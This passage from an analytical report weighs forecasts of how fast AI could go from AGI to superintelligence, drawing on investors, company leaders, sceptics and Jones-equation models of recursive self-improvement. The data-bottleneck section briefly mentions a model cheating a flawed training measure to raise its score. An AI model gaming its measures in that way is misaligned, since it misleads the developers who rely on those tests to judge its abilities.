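In June 2026, Son, then 68, told shareholders that he wanted to do more over the next 10 to 15 years to bring about superintelligence. That period ends between 2036 and 2041, slightly later than his earlier date of 2035, but he was describing his career plans rather than forecasting when superintelligence would arrive. The next month he described 100 trillion AI agents by 2040, with $5 trillion invested in AI every year. AsiaOne's *SoftBank's Son says AI will need $6.4t per year by 2040* (2026), whose title gives the sum in Singapore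 dollars, notes that he did not explain where the number came from.

### What company leaders have written

The heads of AI companies have written more carefully about the pace of change, but they also avoid saying how long it will take to get from AGI to superintelligence. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the takeoff had already started. He called AI's help with AI research a "larval" form of RSI and noted that progress would look very different if a decade of research took a year or a month. He did not say which he expected. He also thought the change would feel gradual to the people living through it.

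Eighteen months later, Altman said on a podcast that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had already said in October that the world was in "the early stages of the singularity" (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*). Because "singularity" has no agreed threshold, the two statements do not contradict each other, but we cannot use them to date the start or end of the interval between AGI and superintelligence.

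People might also choose to lengthen the interval. Altman said on the podcast that he is not very confident a company could "push the button on full RSI" without something going wrong, and that he wants limits on "how fast and how far" it may go. Most timetables assume that developers will go as fast as they can. If governments adopted such limits, superintelligence could take much longer than the technology requires.

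In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, doubts that "powerful AI" would transform the world within days by repeatedly improving its own intelligence, as some people expect. He uses the term for AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and runs as millions of fast copies. He argues that building hardware and running experiments on living things would still take time, and that more intelligence would help less where data is scarce or where people and laws slow things down.

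Amodei estimates that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. Aschenbrenner uses the same tenfold acceleration for AI research, but Amodei is estimating how quickly powerful AI, which already exceeds AGI as defined here, would change medicine. His point about experiments on living things does not apply to software, so an AI company might go from AGI to superintelligence quickly while the effects on health took a decade. The limits on building hardware could slow both.

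### How venture firms argue

Several venture capital firms have published essays about AGI or superintelligence. Sequoia Capital's *2026: This is AGI*, from January 2026, argues that AGI has in effect arrived. It defines AGI as the ability to figure things out and points to agents that can work on their own for long periods. This definition requires much less than matching people at nearly all cognitive work. By this definition, the interval between AGI and superintelligence has already begun, several years before the dates Schmidt and Son give for AGI.

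NFX's *The Case for Venture Capital in the Age of Superintelligence*, by the firm's partner Omri Drory, implies almost no interval between AGI and superintelligence. Drory thinks superintelligence could come as early as 2027 and reports hearing dates of 2027 to 2029 for AGI at private meetings in San Francisco. He expects AI to be as smart as the most intelligent person alive only "briefly" because, he argues, its intelligence grows exponentially and is already "on the near-vertical part of the curve" by the time it reaches the human level. Like Aschenbrenner, he illustrates this with Tim Urban's cartoon.

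The argument does not work as stated, because an exponential curve has no near-vertical part. If AI's ability doubles every year, it takes one year to go from half the human level to the human level, and another year to reach twice the human level. Going from the human level to 1,000 times that level takes ten years. The curve looks steep wherever the graph ends, and changing the scale moves the steep part. Altman makes a similar point in his essay, where he describes progress as one smooth curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind.

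AI will pass through the human level quickly only if the doubling time is already very short, if it shrinks as RSI takes hold, or if the range from an ordinary person to a genius is narrow compared with the distance AI covers in a year. Any of these could be true, but Drory would need evidence for at least one.

In the rest of the essay, Drory expects many delays once superintelligence exists. A superintelligent model without patient data, regulatory approval or links to doctors would not cure cancer "on day one". Companies need years to build these assets, so he concludes that investors should fund them now. Much like Amodei, he expects AI's abilities to grow very fast but its effects to spread slowly.

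GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* explains the firm's investment in a startup of the same name that is pursuing RSI. GV, the venture arm of Google's parent company, co-led a $650 million funding round that valued the startup at $4.65 billion. GV argues that because "AI is code, and now AI can code", it should be possible for AI to improve itself. Recursive is building a system that finds its own weaknesses, writes tests for them, runs experiments and rewrites its own code. The first goal is a system with the ability of "50,000 PhDs" that works on AI itself before moving on to subjects such as medicine and fusion.

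GV gives no date for this goal and no estimate of how long superintelligence would take afterwards. Its main argument that the goal is achievable is that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so machines could in principle be far more efficient than today's, just as aircraft came to fly faster than birds. This is a good reason to think that large improvements are possible, but we can't infer from it how many rounds of self-improvement they would take or how long each would last.

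GV and the San Francisco consensus also start from different views of scaling. In Schmidt's 2025 version of the consensus, scaling alone leads to superintelligence. GV wants the industry to explore new "S-curves", investors' term for technologies that improve rapidly and then level off. Huxiu's *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, describes investors as backing RSI partly because they worry that scaling brings diminishing returns and are looking for the next source of growth.

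RSI startups raised more than $3 billion in the six months to October 2026, according to Huxiu. Ineffable Intelligence, founded by the AlphaGo developer David Silver, raised $1.1 billion, and Discovery Loop, co-founded by Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean, raised $1 billion. Mirendil went from a valuation of $1 billion to talks at $5 billion within a quarter. Huxiu adds that none of these companies had yet made the full loop work and that Recursive had not shown results that outsiders could verify.

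Recursive committed $410 million, nearly two-thirds of the money it had raised, to a single deal for computing power from Amazon (Dina, 2026, *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal*). It called this the smallest such deal it would sign. Its founders evidently think the self-improvement loop needs a lot of computing power and do not expect better software to make up for a shortage of chips.

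### Why a valuation does not reveal a date

Investors can value a company without proven results at $4.65 billion without considering success likely or close, because a few very large returns can cover many losses. NFX notes that even the best early-stage investors lose money on more than half of their deals, while a few companies in each fund return 50 or 100 times the investment. A hypothetical investor in an RSI startup might reason as follows.

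| Outcome after ten years | Chance | Return on $1 | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company fails | 70% | $0 | $0 |
| A larger company buys it for its staff | 20% | $1 | $0.20 |
| It sells useful research tools | 8% | $10 | $0.80 |
| Self-improvement works as hoped | 2% | $100 | $2.00 |
| Average | | | $3.00 |

The investor gives the founders' main idea a 2% chance of working but still expects to triple the money on average, a return of about 12% a year. If the company failed in those cases too, the average would drop to $1.00 and the investment would no longer be worth making. A small chance of an enormous gain therefore provides nearly all of the profit. The example leaves out the new shares issued in later funding rounds, which would reduce every return.

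The price doesn't show when the investor thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of having arrived, because the 2% is the chance that this particular company succeeds. Two investors with different forecasts could pay the same price. One might expect superintelligence by 2032 but think that a larger laboratory will probably build it. The other might expect it after 2100, if ever, and still see a 2% chance that Recursive finds a shortcut.

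The price is even weaker evidence about the interval. A company that automated AI research could become worth 100 times as much long before superintelligence, because its tools would be valuable immediately. Its investors would profit whether superintelligence took one more year or twenty.

### Aschenbrenner's fund

Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, invests in companies likely to gain from AI. According to Insider Monkey's *Situational Awareness Stock Portfolio*, the fund reportedly peaked near $45 billion. It had borrowed heavily to increase its returns, and when AI shares fell suddenly in July 2026, its banks demanded more collateral and it nearly collapsed. It sold much of its portfolio of listed shares to Citadel, the investor Ken Griffin's firm.

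Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts the fund's third-quarter loss at 65%. The fund was still up 88.5% for the year through September. These figures imply that $100 invested in January had grown to about $539 by the end of June (188.5 ÷ 0.35) and fallen to $188.50 by the end of September. AI shares fell again in October.

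Neither the fund's gain nor its loss tests Aschenbrenner's forecast of a one-year interval. The fund profits when demand for AI raises share prices, which can happen whether superintelligence follows AGI in one year, in ten years or never. Its near-collapse had more to do with debt and a sudden change of mood in the market than with the forecast. The fund does show that he takes his view of AI seriously enough to risk a great deal of money on it.

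### Incentives and inside knowledge

Most of these investors and executives gain if others believe them. SoftBank's total investment in OpenAI was due to pass $60 billion by the end of 2026. At the shareholder meeting where Son promised to stay on and bring about superintelligence, he complained that SoftBank's shares were valued at only half the value of its assets. Schmidt co-founded a data-centre company, and when he spoke in favour of data centres in space, he immediately mentioned his stake in a rocket company. NFX, named after network effects, argues that companies with network effects will become more valuable when superintelligence arrives.

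Investors who bet billions on a view probably hold it sincerely, and the risk of losing money gives them a reason to think hard, but their forecasts can still be wrong. Son made a fortune from an early investment in the Chinese retailer Alibaba but lost heavily on the office company WeWork. SoftBank's main technology fund lost $27 billion in one financial year and $32 billion in the next (Daniel, 2024, *SoftBank’s billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth*).

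Some of them also have information that the public lacks. Altman, Amodei and Clark can see models and experiments months before release, and Schmidt's reviews gave him a view of RSI research. Outsiders can rarely check what such people report. Schmidt's inside view in March made him more cautious than the consensus. That is a reason to take his report seriously, because a more exciting one would have suited his investments better.

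Altman's call for limits on RSI also carries some weight because the limits would restrict his own company. In October 2026, Son too warned that superintelligence could become "super dangerous" (Constantin, 2026, *Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands could be "super dangerous"*). But such a warning can also serve as advertising, because it implies that the product is very powerful.

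Even if every author were sincere and well informed, the group would lean towards short timetables, because people who expect RSI to work soon are the most likely to found RSI companies, fund them and write essays about them. They also talk to each other. Schmidt describes the consensus as what "everyone in San Francisco" believes, then corrects this to everyone he knows, and Drory takes his AGI dates from private meetings in the same city. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be.

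## Sceptics: a long interval, or no sudden jump

Most of today's sceptics accept that AI is improving quickly and already helps with AI research, but they dispute how much follows from this. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) divides the short-interval view into three claims: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Each claim covers both where AI is heading and how fast, so a critic can accept the direction but reject the timetable.

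The sceptics object to different parts of the timetable. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, argues that even fully automated AI research would probably not lead to runaway improvement. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect new AI abilities to take decades to change the economy. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that nobody has given good reasons to believe that growth in intelligence sustains itself.

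### Naam: the loop is real but too weak

In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026), Naam expects "incredibly rapid AI progress" by the standards of almost any other technology. But he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

In a simplified model, new chips and human researchers on their own improve AI by 1 unit a year, and each unit of improvement speeds up research enough to add a further fraction *f* of a unit. The total is then 1 + *f* + *f*² + …, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − *f*) as long as *f* is below 1. At *f* = 0.5 the loop doubles the speed of progress, and at *f* = 1 the total grows without limit. If the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to reach that point, *f* is 0.1 to 0.2 and progress is only 11% to 25% faster.

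The scenario writers disagree about how much progress separates AGI from superintelligence, so the interval could still be short or long with such a weak loop. If progress were 25% faster, Patel's six years of progress would take about five years and Aschenbrenner's ten would take eight. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 118 years of human-only work would take 94, though that figure assumes a fixed number of researchers and chips.

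Naam supports his estimate of the loop's strength with several kinds of data, but he calls it tentative. The estimate depends on how quickly the returns to research diminish, which is hard to measure.

One sceptical argument concerns the length of task that AI can do alone. METR measures this as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI completes at a given success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts of this length with data from OpenAI and Google on real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The lengths projected in AI 2027 are 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114 times Google's. When the scenario has AI completing a month of full-time work, about 160 hours, the OpenAI ratio implies a task of less than an hour and a half.

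Exponential growth could close even a gap this large fairly soon. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings and a 111-fold gap just under seven, so if task length doubled every four months, the forecasts would be 20 to 27 months early. Naam replies that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict, though that is a short period to extrapolate from. The comparison is also better evidence of when AI will automate AI research than of how soon superintelligence would follow.

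Naam also warns against treating AI activity as a measure of research. In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026), he notes that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If that relationship held at every scale, doubling the tokens would produce about 7% more experiments.

The best reply is the one Kokotajlo and Lifland give to the bottleneck objection. They argue that a better researcher learns more from each experiment. OpenAI's researchers may have run only slightly more experiments but much better ones, and a simple count would not show the improvement. But if a shortage of chips limited the number of experiments, the figure supports the sceptics.

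### Is progress speeding up?

Naam sees no sign of runaway acceleration so far. He adds that Anthropic describes more powerful AI as key to maintaining the current pace, so AI's help may be keeping progress from slowing down. In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) summarizes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last.

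METR's assessment of Anthropic is the main evidence against Naam here. According to Salvaggio, METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On these figures, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. In the simplified model above, this corresponds to an *f* of about 0.4, which is two to four times the values in Naam's range but still well below 1.

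The METR figure has weaknesses. Anthropic commissioned the report and removed the evidence METR found most useful, saying it might help competitors. Smith adds that the report uses Anthropic's own index of AI capability instead of the better-known public one. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October.

Even if *f* is below 1 today, it could rise as AI takes over the parts of research that people still do. This is probably the strongest answer to Naam, since human researchers still read, choose and approve much of the work in today's loop. Naam anticipates this argument and replies that full automation would not remove diminishing returns. That is true, but the two sides disagree about whether the returns diminish too fast.

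Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, reaches a conclusion similar to Naam's. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026), published in March, he predicted a year or more of rapid progress as coding assistants made hard engineering problems approachable, but no fast takeoff. In September, in *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026), he suggested that people inside the leading laboratories might overestimate the pace because they were already anxious about AI and now watch thousands of agents do fairly productive work every day. He recalls that the main risks people warned of in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive on the predicted dates.

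### Would a million agents help?

Schmidt's scenario of a million AI researchers assumes that having enough of them can make up for each researcher's limits. Naam argues that extra agents mostly add speed. They can solve many problems at once, but in experiments, adding more agents improves success on harder problems by less and less, and may eventually stop improving it at all. So he doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

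Many observers credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, which complicates this argument. The solution shows that swarms can achieve more than results on small groups of agents might suggest, though one success doesn't show that they can produce breakthroughs repeatedly, or that the same model working alone would have failed. Naam acknowledges that there is less experimental data than he would like.

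His argument also weakens Aschenbrenner's case less than Schmidt's. Aschenbrenner had already allowed for very steep diminishing returns from adding workers, since he assumed that a workforce several hundred thousand times larger would speed up progress only tenfold.

### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the products that companies build with them, and both from the slow process by which people and organisations change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to redesign buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take a similar time to transform the economy.

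They also doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that can rise far above the human level in every area. Computers can play chess far better than people, but much of the difficulty in predicting elections comes from chance and missing information, so they expect AI to have little advantage there over well-trained people with simple tools. If many important tasks are more like predicting elections than playing chess, AI might never reach superintelligence as defined here, however fast its methods improve.

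geohot, as the programmer George Hotz calls himself online, reached similar doubts by running a hardware company. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026), he writes that he used to believe in a fast takeoff until he had to deal with suppliers who shipped the wrong part and chips that warped in the oven. Making a chip takes three months, and a ship from China takes three weeks however clever the customer is.

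Hendrik Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, quantifies this intuition with a simulation. His agents look for improvements by testing hypotheses one after another. More intelligent agents choose promising hypotheses more often, but each test takes the same time for every agent. An agent that always chose the best available hypothesis finished in 9.4 units of time when tests were quick, and in 902 when each test took 100 times as long. An agent nine times as likely as another to make an informed choice finished between 1.8 and 8.9 times sooner, depending on the scenario.

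The limit on what intelligence can do comes largely from Luuk's set-up. The agents can't invent a faster test, run thousands of tests side by side or replace an experiment with a calculation, all of which human scientists do. Luuk accepts that the limit is much weaker in purely digital fields, where trial and error is fast. AI research is mostly digital, though it needs chips and long training runs.

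So the argument from slow adoption, like Amodei's about medicine, is compatible with a short interval between AGI and superintelligence. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that models may improve quickly, but that society would change beyond recognition only if the whole economy, including all the physical work, improved itself.

### The people left in the loop

In September 2026, Narayanan extended the argument to AI research itself, in response to an Anthropic chart showing how much of the company's research and development Claude was taking over. Some readers took the chart as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion. Narayanan objected that they had skipped several steps, because an AI can do a task it is given without automating the whole process around that task, and automating the process does not necessarily speed up progress, let alone cause an intelligence explosion.

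He cites software engineering as a precedent. A year earlier, many people thought that once AI wrote nearly all the code, output would explode and engineers would become unnecessary. Many companies have since more or less reached that level of automation, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. It is unclear whether users are better off.

Narayanan expects the same in research. Once people understand work well enough to specify it, they can give it to AI. They are left with the work between the tasks, which is hard to describe but essential. In Anthropic's chart, the highest level of automation, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, was still at 0%. Narayanan also worries that researchers who use similar models will have increasingly similar ideas, so each could become more productive while the field slows down.

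Patel accepts much of this. He has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less useful at work. He says they are still worse than people at almost everything, and thinks it is "totally wrong" to expect GPT-6 to automate office work. But he thinks AI research is unusual because so many of its results are easy to check.

The software precedent is therefore weaker than it looks. A company that sells software has to persuade customers to use it, and the results are hard to judge, whereas an AI laboratory is its own customer and can measure whether a training method works. Patel's answer is less convincing on the work between tasks, such as noticing that a line of research is not worth pursuing. He can fairly reply that AI has already taken over much work that once seemed too vague to specify, but Narayanan's prediction is about the work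 AI has not yet taken over.

Narayanan does not rule out full RSI. He thinks people keep control of AI partly because they remain a bottleneck, and that regulators would do better to target a closed loop without people than to limit computing power.

### Thorstad: the missing argument for sustained growth

Philosophers have also criticised Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad examines the idea that self-improving AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. This requires intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate for a long time, which Thorstad considers an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence.

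He expects the opposite, partly because ideas get harder to find and because bottlenecks and physical limits slow the process. He also argues that large increases in a system's inputs may produce much smaller increases in intelligence. Chess programs, for example, have needed exponentially more computing power for steady gains in rating.

The philosopher David Chalmers defended the idea of an intelligence explosion by assuming that any increase in intelligence proportionately increases the ability to design intelligent systems. If this holds, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designers can build one about 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on without end. Thorstad argues that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom gives enough reason to think such growth would continue over many rounds.

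A computer scientist writing for CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, made a similar case in January 2018. He found it "very plausible" that designing machines has the same diminishing returns as chess, and concluded that the burden of proof is on those who believe in an intelligence explosion.

The chess example is weaker than it seems, because chess ratings are logarithmic. A 400-point lead means the stronger player should score about ten times as much as the weaker one, and an 800-point lead means about a hundred times as much. Steady gains in rating are therefore exponential gains in the odds of winning. Whether returns diminish depends on the scale used, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence.

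People who expect a short interval can also make a weaker claim, that growth will last long enough to take AI from the level of a good researcher to well beyond the best. This does not require growth through many orders of magnitude, and a loop that fades after a hundredfold improvement might be enough. Thorstad's challenge still applies, because someone has to show that the loop lasts that long. Philosophical argument cannot show this, so later work has tried to measure the returns to AI research directly.

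### Data and the choice of goals

Another objection is that AI could automate the coding and the experiments but would then run short of data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* raises this against both AI 2027 and *Situational Awareness*. Cindy Wu, who criticised Patel's essay on X, added that much of the work of building AGI is turning vague aims into goals that a model can pursue without cheating. An AI that trains against a flawed measure may raise its score without becoming more capable.

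Patel concedes that data is a big part of AI progress. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the improvement in the first phase of training than better designs did. But the data had improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and generating artificial text. Machine learning researchers can do this work without expertise in other fields, so Patel expects automated researchers to do it too.

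This is a good answer for the general text that models learn from first. It doesn't fully answer Tadepalli's objection about medicine, law and business, where the useful data may be in private records, or may not exist until somebody tries something and records the result, in which case better filtering can't supply it.

Patel disputes Wu's point about goals. He sees no gap between the measure and the goal in the first phase of training, because predicting unseen text is both. For later phases, he relies on many different tests. These make cheating harder, but developers would still have to notice when a model had learned to pass them without gaining the ability they are meant to measure.

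### What has happened to the sceptics' claims of 2025

Later events have weakened some sceptical arguments. Mohamed El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025) found nothing in the record of the previous three years to support the case for an intelligence explosion.

| Sceptical claim in 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI makes no original discoveries. | Overtaken. AI has solved open research problems in mathematics, including a Millennium Prize problem. |
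| AI progress shows no acceleration. | Now in dispute. METR and the economists Garicano and Imas find acceleration, while Naam sees no sign of a runaway. |
| Models remain narrow. | Largely stands. Patel still calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence, though it is much better than GPT-3 at nearly everything. |
| Further progress costs more and more. | Stands. Garicano and Imas find the same. |
| No AI has improved itself autonomously over a long period. | Stands. Anthropic's chart in September showed nothing at the highest level of automation. |

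El Louadi made the narrower claim that no leading model had come up with a fundamentally new design for AI systems. The results in mathematics do not refute this, but they remove the main reason for thinking a model could not do so.

Two of his charts were weak evidence even at the time. He calculated the first, which shows smooth progress with no sudden upturn, from the growth in computing power and a formula linking computing power to performance. The calculation leaves out better algorithms, so the chart could not have shown self-improvement even if it had been happening. The second shows annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose nearly fivefold. But gains have to shrink as scores approach the maximum of 100%.

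Sceptics who said that AI could not do something have generally fared worse than those who said that its abilities would not add up to an explosion. Naam makes the second argument, but he notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he "could well be next." Noah Smith, who wrote the introduction to Naam's essay, thinks AI will look godlike by 2040 with or without an explosion. On that view, superintelligence arrives through steady progress, with no sudden jump in any one year.

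### Where the two camps part

Both camps now agree that AI speeds up parts of AI research. *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for tests of what would happen next, because experts disagree so widely. The disagreement comes down to a few questions of fact:

- If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, would each doubling of algorithmic efficiency take less time than the one before? Naam's estimate implies that it would take more, and Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that it would take less.
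- How much more can a better researcher learn from the same experiments? If the answer is "a lot", a shortage of chips matters less.
- Can AI take over the work between tasks, such as deciding what is worth trying? Narayanan expects people to remain necessary for it, while a short interval requires AI to do it well.
- Does skill at AI research carry over to medicine, law and management without large amounts of new data from those fields?
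- How many years of progress at today's pace separate AGI from superintelligence? If the answer is five, even Naam's weak loop gives an interval of about four years.

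## Does research effort yield enough to keep progress accelerating?

Suppose AI does all the research at a company whose stock of chips stays the same. Better algorithms let those chips run more AI researchers, which speeds up progress. But each new improvement is harder to find than the last, which slows it down. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation that can be used to compare these two effects. He wanted to explain growth in whole economies, but many people who model recursive self-improvement now start from it, including Ord, as well as Cunningham and colleagues.

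### Jones's equation

Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency and *L* the amount of research labour. The speed at which efficiency improves is then:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

The constant δ (delta) stands for the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort, because people working on a problem at the same time often try the same ideas. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.5 if λ is 0.6.

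The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate of efficiency, δ · L^λ · A^(−β). If β is 0.3, every doubling of efficiency lowers this growth rate by 19% unless the number of researchers rises. A constant number of human researchers would therefore improve algorithms by a smaller percentage each year.

With AI researchers, the workforce grows as the algorithms improve. If *C* is the computing power available to run them, the amount of AI labour is L = C · A, so algorithms that are twice as efficient let the same chips do the work of twice as many researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

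dA/dt = δ · (C · A)^λ · A^(1−β) = k · A^p, where k = δ · C^λ and p = 1 + λ − β

Because *C* is fixed, *k* is constant, and *p* determines whether efficiency doubles faster or slower over time. If *p* is 1, efficiency grows exponentially, so every doubling takes the same time. Successive doublings take less time if *p* is above 1 and more if it is below 1.

The exponent *p* is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, or equivalently when the returns ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1. Most of the literature uses this ratio, but Ord's paper uses the letter *r* for the exponent called *p* here. The ratio and the exponent pass 1 together but usually differ otherwise. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, for example, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.3. Putting 2 into Ord's equation would imply that each doubling takes half as long as the last, when it actually takes 81% as long.

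Ord also points out that this is a model of a "labour explosion", not an intelligence explosion. The chips run more and more AI researchers, but none of them gets any cleverer. The equation may therefore understate what could happen, since a company could also use its AI researchers to design more intelligent ones.

### Ten doublings

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes 4 months and λ is 0.6. Each doubling then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

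| | β = 0.3 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns ratio *r* | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Exponent *p* | 1.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| First doubling | 4.0 months | 4.0 months | 4.0 months |
| Second doubling | 3.2 months | 4.0 months | 4.9 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.7 months | 4.0 months | 9.2 months |
| Tenth doubling | 0.6 months | 4.0 months | 26.0 months |
| All ten doublings | 19 months | 40 months | 121 months |

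Ten doublings make the algorithms about 1,000 times as efficient. Aschenbrenner's 100,000-fold improvement would require about 17 doublings, which would take 21 months at β = 0.3, less than six years at β = 0.6 and 48 years at β = 0.9. At β = 0.3, infinitely many doublings would occur within 21.3 months, so this path is an intelligence explosion in the strict sense.

It would be hard to tell early on which of these paths a company was following. After one year, efficiency would have doubled 4 times at β = 0.3, 3 times at β = 0.6 and about 2.5 times at β = 0.9. Because efficiency measurements are rough, even the company's own researchers might not know whether progress was about to take off or fade.

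The totals also depend heavily on the starting speed. If the first doubling took 1 month instead of 4, every total would be a quarter as long, and even the slowing path would reach a 1,000-fold improvement in two and a half years. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated that efficiency was doubling about every 6 months. Their rough guess was that full automation might cut this to a month or two, because a company could run the equivalent of millions of researchers.

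They also calculated how long later doublings would take if the first took a month and *r* was only 0.7, ignoring duplicated effort. The next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so AI software would still become about 30 times better in a little under a year. They compare this, very roughly, to a recent year of progress from better software and more chips combined. So self-improvement that slows down can still take AI from AGI to superintelligence quickly, if it starts fast and the gap between them is not too large. With *r* at 3, the next four doublings would take only 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

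The returns ratio shows whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. If λ were 0.3 and β 0.15, *r* would still be 2, but ten doublings would take 26 months instead of 19. All these calculations assume that each improvement takes effect at once, with no generation time between one AI system and the next.

### Estimating the returns ratio

*r* is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Forethought illustrates this with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. One researcher doubles efficiency by writing two papers over two months, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it takes six, they need three months, and progress slows down. If it takes four, they need two months again, and the pace stays the same.

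Nobody has yet observed AI doing all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so modellers estimate *r* from the history of human research. Jones's equation implies that when research effort grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows *r* times as fast, so *r* can be estimated by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort. For algorithms in general, Forethought divides a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, and gets about 4. Forethought advises treating this figure with particular caution.

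Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, developed statistical methods that allow for random variation and sudden jumps, such as the chess program Stockfish's abrupt improvement in 2020, when its developers added neural networks. The table gives Erdil et al.'s estimates for five fields, with central values from Forethought. It also includes an estimate for language models by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which appears in a comparison of published figures in Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

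| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Linear programming (optimising under constraints) | 1.1 | 0.25–3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Satisfiability solvers (checking logical conditions) | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |

Five of the six central estimates are above 1, but only the ranges for language models and satisfiability solvers lie entirely above it. The language-model estimate is the most relevant to today's AI and is evidence for acceleration.

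The ranges leave out some of the uncertainty because they don't account for the choice of data. To estimate *r* for chess programs, a researcher has to decide whether "research effort" means the few people who work on the best programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow group usually grows much faster, which lowers the estimate of *r*. Erdil and colleagues found that often no measure of effort fitted the data significantly better than the assumption that effort made no difference. With data that weak, an estimate of *r* depends heavily on what the modeller assumed beforehand.

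Forethought then adjusts the estimates in both directions. Most of the AI figures cover only training efficiency. Counting improvements made after training and faster ways to run models might double *r*, and counting new abilities that do not show up as efficiency might double it again, giving a best guess of 1 to 4. But the historical gains came while computing power was growing rapidly, and researchers might have made fewer discoveries without the extra chips. For a fixed stock of chips, Forethought lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2.

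That range has 1 near its middle on a logarithmic scale, so it hardly favours acceleration over fading. The adjustments matter more than the data, because they first multiply the estimate by up to four and then halve it. Historical research provides weak evidence for acceleration, and the case would be much stronger if someone could measure how fast algorithms improve when the number of chips does not grow.

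The returns ratio *r* must also fall eventually, because research cannot improve algorithms beyond their physical limits. Forethought sees no reason for the limit to be just above the level of the first AI that can automate AI research. People are unlikely to be the most intelligent beings possible, and training such an AI will probably take far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood. If the limit is far away, *r* could stay above 1 long enough for AI to go well past human level.

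### How long and how large a takeoff might be

In 2023, Davidson built one of the first formal models of a takeoff. It started from the computing power that training an AGI might take, then simulated how chips and algorithms would improve and spending would grow as AI took over more of the work. Davidson's median estimate was about three years from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. Superintelligence would then probably follow within a year. Most of this takeoff therefore happens before AGI and doesn't count towards the time from AGI to superintelligence.

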